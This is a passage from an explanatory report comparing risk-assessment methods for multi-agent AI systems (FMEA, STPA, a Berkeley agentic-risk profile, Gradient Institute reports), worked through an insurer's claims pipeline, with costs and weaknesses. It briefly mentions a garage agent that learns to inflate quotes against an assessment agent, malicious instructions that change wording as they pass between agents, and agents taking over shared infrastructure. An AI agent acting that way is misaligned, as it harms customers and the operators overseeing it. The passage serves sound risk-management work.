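In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which the US military introduced in the late 1940s, analysts go through a system part by part and ask how each part could fail, what would follow and how anyone would notice. They traditionally score severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the three scores.

This produces the ranking that the Gradient Institute reports lack, but the scores can be misleading. The insurer might score both double tax (4 × 5 × 9) and the leak of a policy file (9 × 2 × 10) at 180, although double tax is a steady loss of money and the leak is a rare and irreversible harm. The American and German car industries dropped the multiplication from their joint FMEA handbook in 2019 and now use a table of priorities that gives severity the most weight.

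FMEA would probably find the double tax, since one agent makes a definite mistake. It could more easily miss quotes that rise gradually because the network's agent has adapted to the assessment agent always cutting them. In that case, neither agent has failed at its own task. It helps if analysts list the handoffs as separate parts, but the method still starts from parts that fail.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts from the losses an organisation wants to avoid. Analysts draw a diagram of who controls what and what feedback each controller gets. They then ask how each control action could cause harm if it is taken, if it is not taken, if it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or if it lasts too long or not long enough. For example, a payment could go unapproved when a customer needs the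 money, or could be approved before the garage has corrected its quote.

For the insurer, the drawing would show that the head of claims sets the rules for accepting quotes but never learns what the repairs cost. That missing feedback explains both the gradual price increases and the missing parts, and the insurer can get it by comparing settlements with final bills. STPA gives no probabilities, and it takes skilled people some time. A reasonable combination is FMEA for each agent and handoff, STPA for the payment process as a whole, and the three tiers to determine which of the resulting controls the insurer can apply alone.

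Madkour, Newman and colleagues published the Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile at the University of California, Berkeley, in February 2026. The profile is closer to a management programme. It adapts the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's general AI framework, whose four functions are to govern, map, measure and manage. Reid and colleagues adopt its advice to treat every request as untrusted until the system has verified it. They also cite its warning that a malicious instruction could change its wording as it spreads between agents, as some computer viruses change their code. An organisation that already uses the institute's framework may find the profile easier to adopt, and can also ask who is able to apply each control.

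### Weaknesses of the Australian framework

Neither Gradient Institute report has a scale for likelihood or severity. Reid and colleagues left it out deliberately because the same failure can be trivial in one deployment and disastrous in another. That is a fair reason, but two assessors could follow both reports closely and still reach opposite decisions. The insurer could decide about double tax only because it had set a limit of 50,000 euros beforehand. It has no such limit for a leaked policy file, and would have to agree on one that takes its customers' interests into account.

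The evidence for some of the controls is thin. Reid and colleagues rank structured handoffs among the most effective, partly because of Barrak's experiments, but those experiments cannot isolate the effect of the handoff. Extra database fields also showed no sign of helping in Microsoft's discount workplace. The 2026 report suggests adding a dissenting agent, but experiments with this have had mixed results. It also suggests mixing models, but acknowledges that doing so did not prevent the AI Village's problems. An operator should treat the controls as candidates to test.

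Records of real failures would help, but companies seldom publish them. The authors say that public databases mostly contain dramatic cases, while the subtle failures that firms find internally stay private. Much of what the 2026 report describes for open environments, such as agents taking over shared infrastructure, has not yet happened on any scale, and the report presents it as a possibility, not a forecast. The department's summary of Reid and colleagues also notes that none of the failure modes is entirely new, so experience with markets, computer networks and human organisations can supply some of the missing evidence.

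The method works best for agents with narrow jobs. The assessor must list what could go wrong, which nobody can do for a general assistant that may take on almost any task. Reid and colleagues report that many such systems never get beyond the experimental stage because risk assessors refuse to approve them. They suggest approving each of the agent's plans instead of the agent itself, or gradually giving the agent more freedom, as with an apprentice. Both ideas are plausible but untested, and an agent, unlike an apprentice, cannot be held responsible for its mistakes.

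Cost is the most practical objection. The number of possible situations grows very quickly with the number of agents, and every version needs repeated runs. For the insurer, the cost is manageable. Running its 3,600 test claims with each of three models in the garage agent's role, at 50 cents a claim, costs 5,400 euros. The pilot's checks bring the total to 12,900 euros plus staff time, whereas double tax alone could cost the insurer 120,000 euros a year.

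If a small insurer handled 500 claims a year with the same error rates, it and its customers would lose about 6,000 euros a year from double tax and missing parts, which is less than half the cost of those tests. Its staff could check every claim for 2,500 euros, so it would probably do better to start with those checks.
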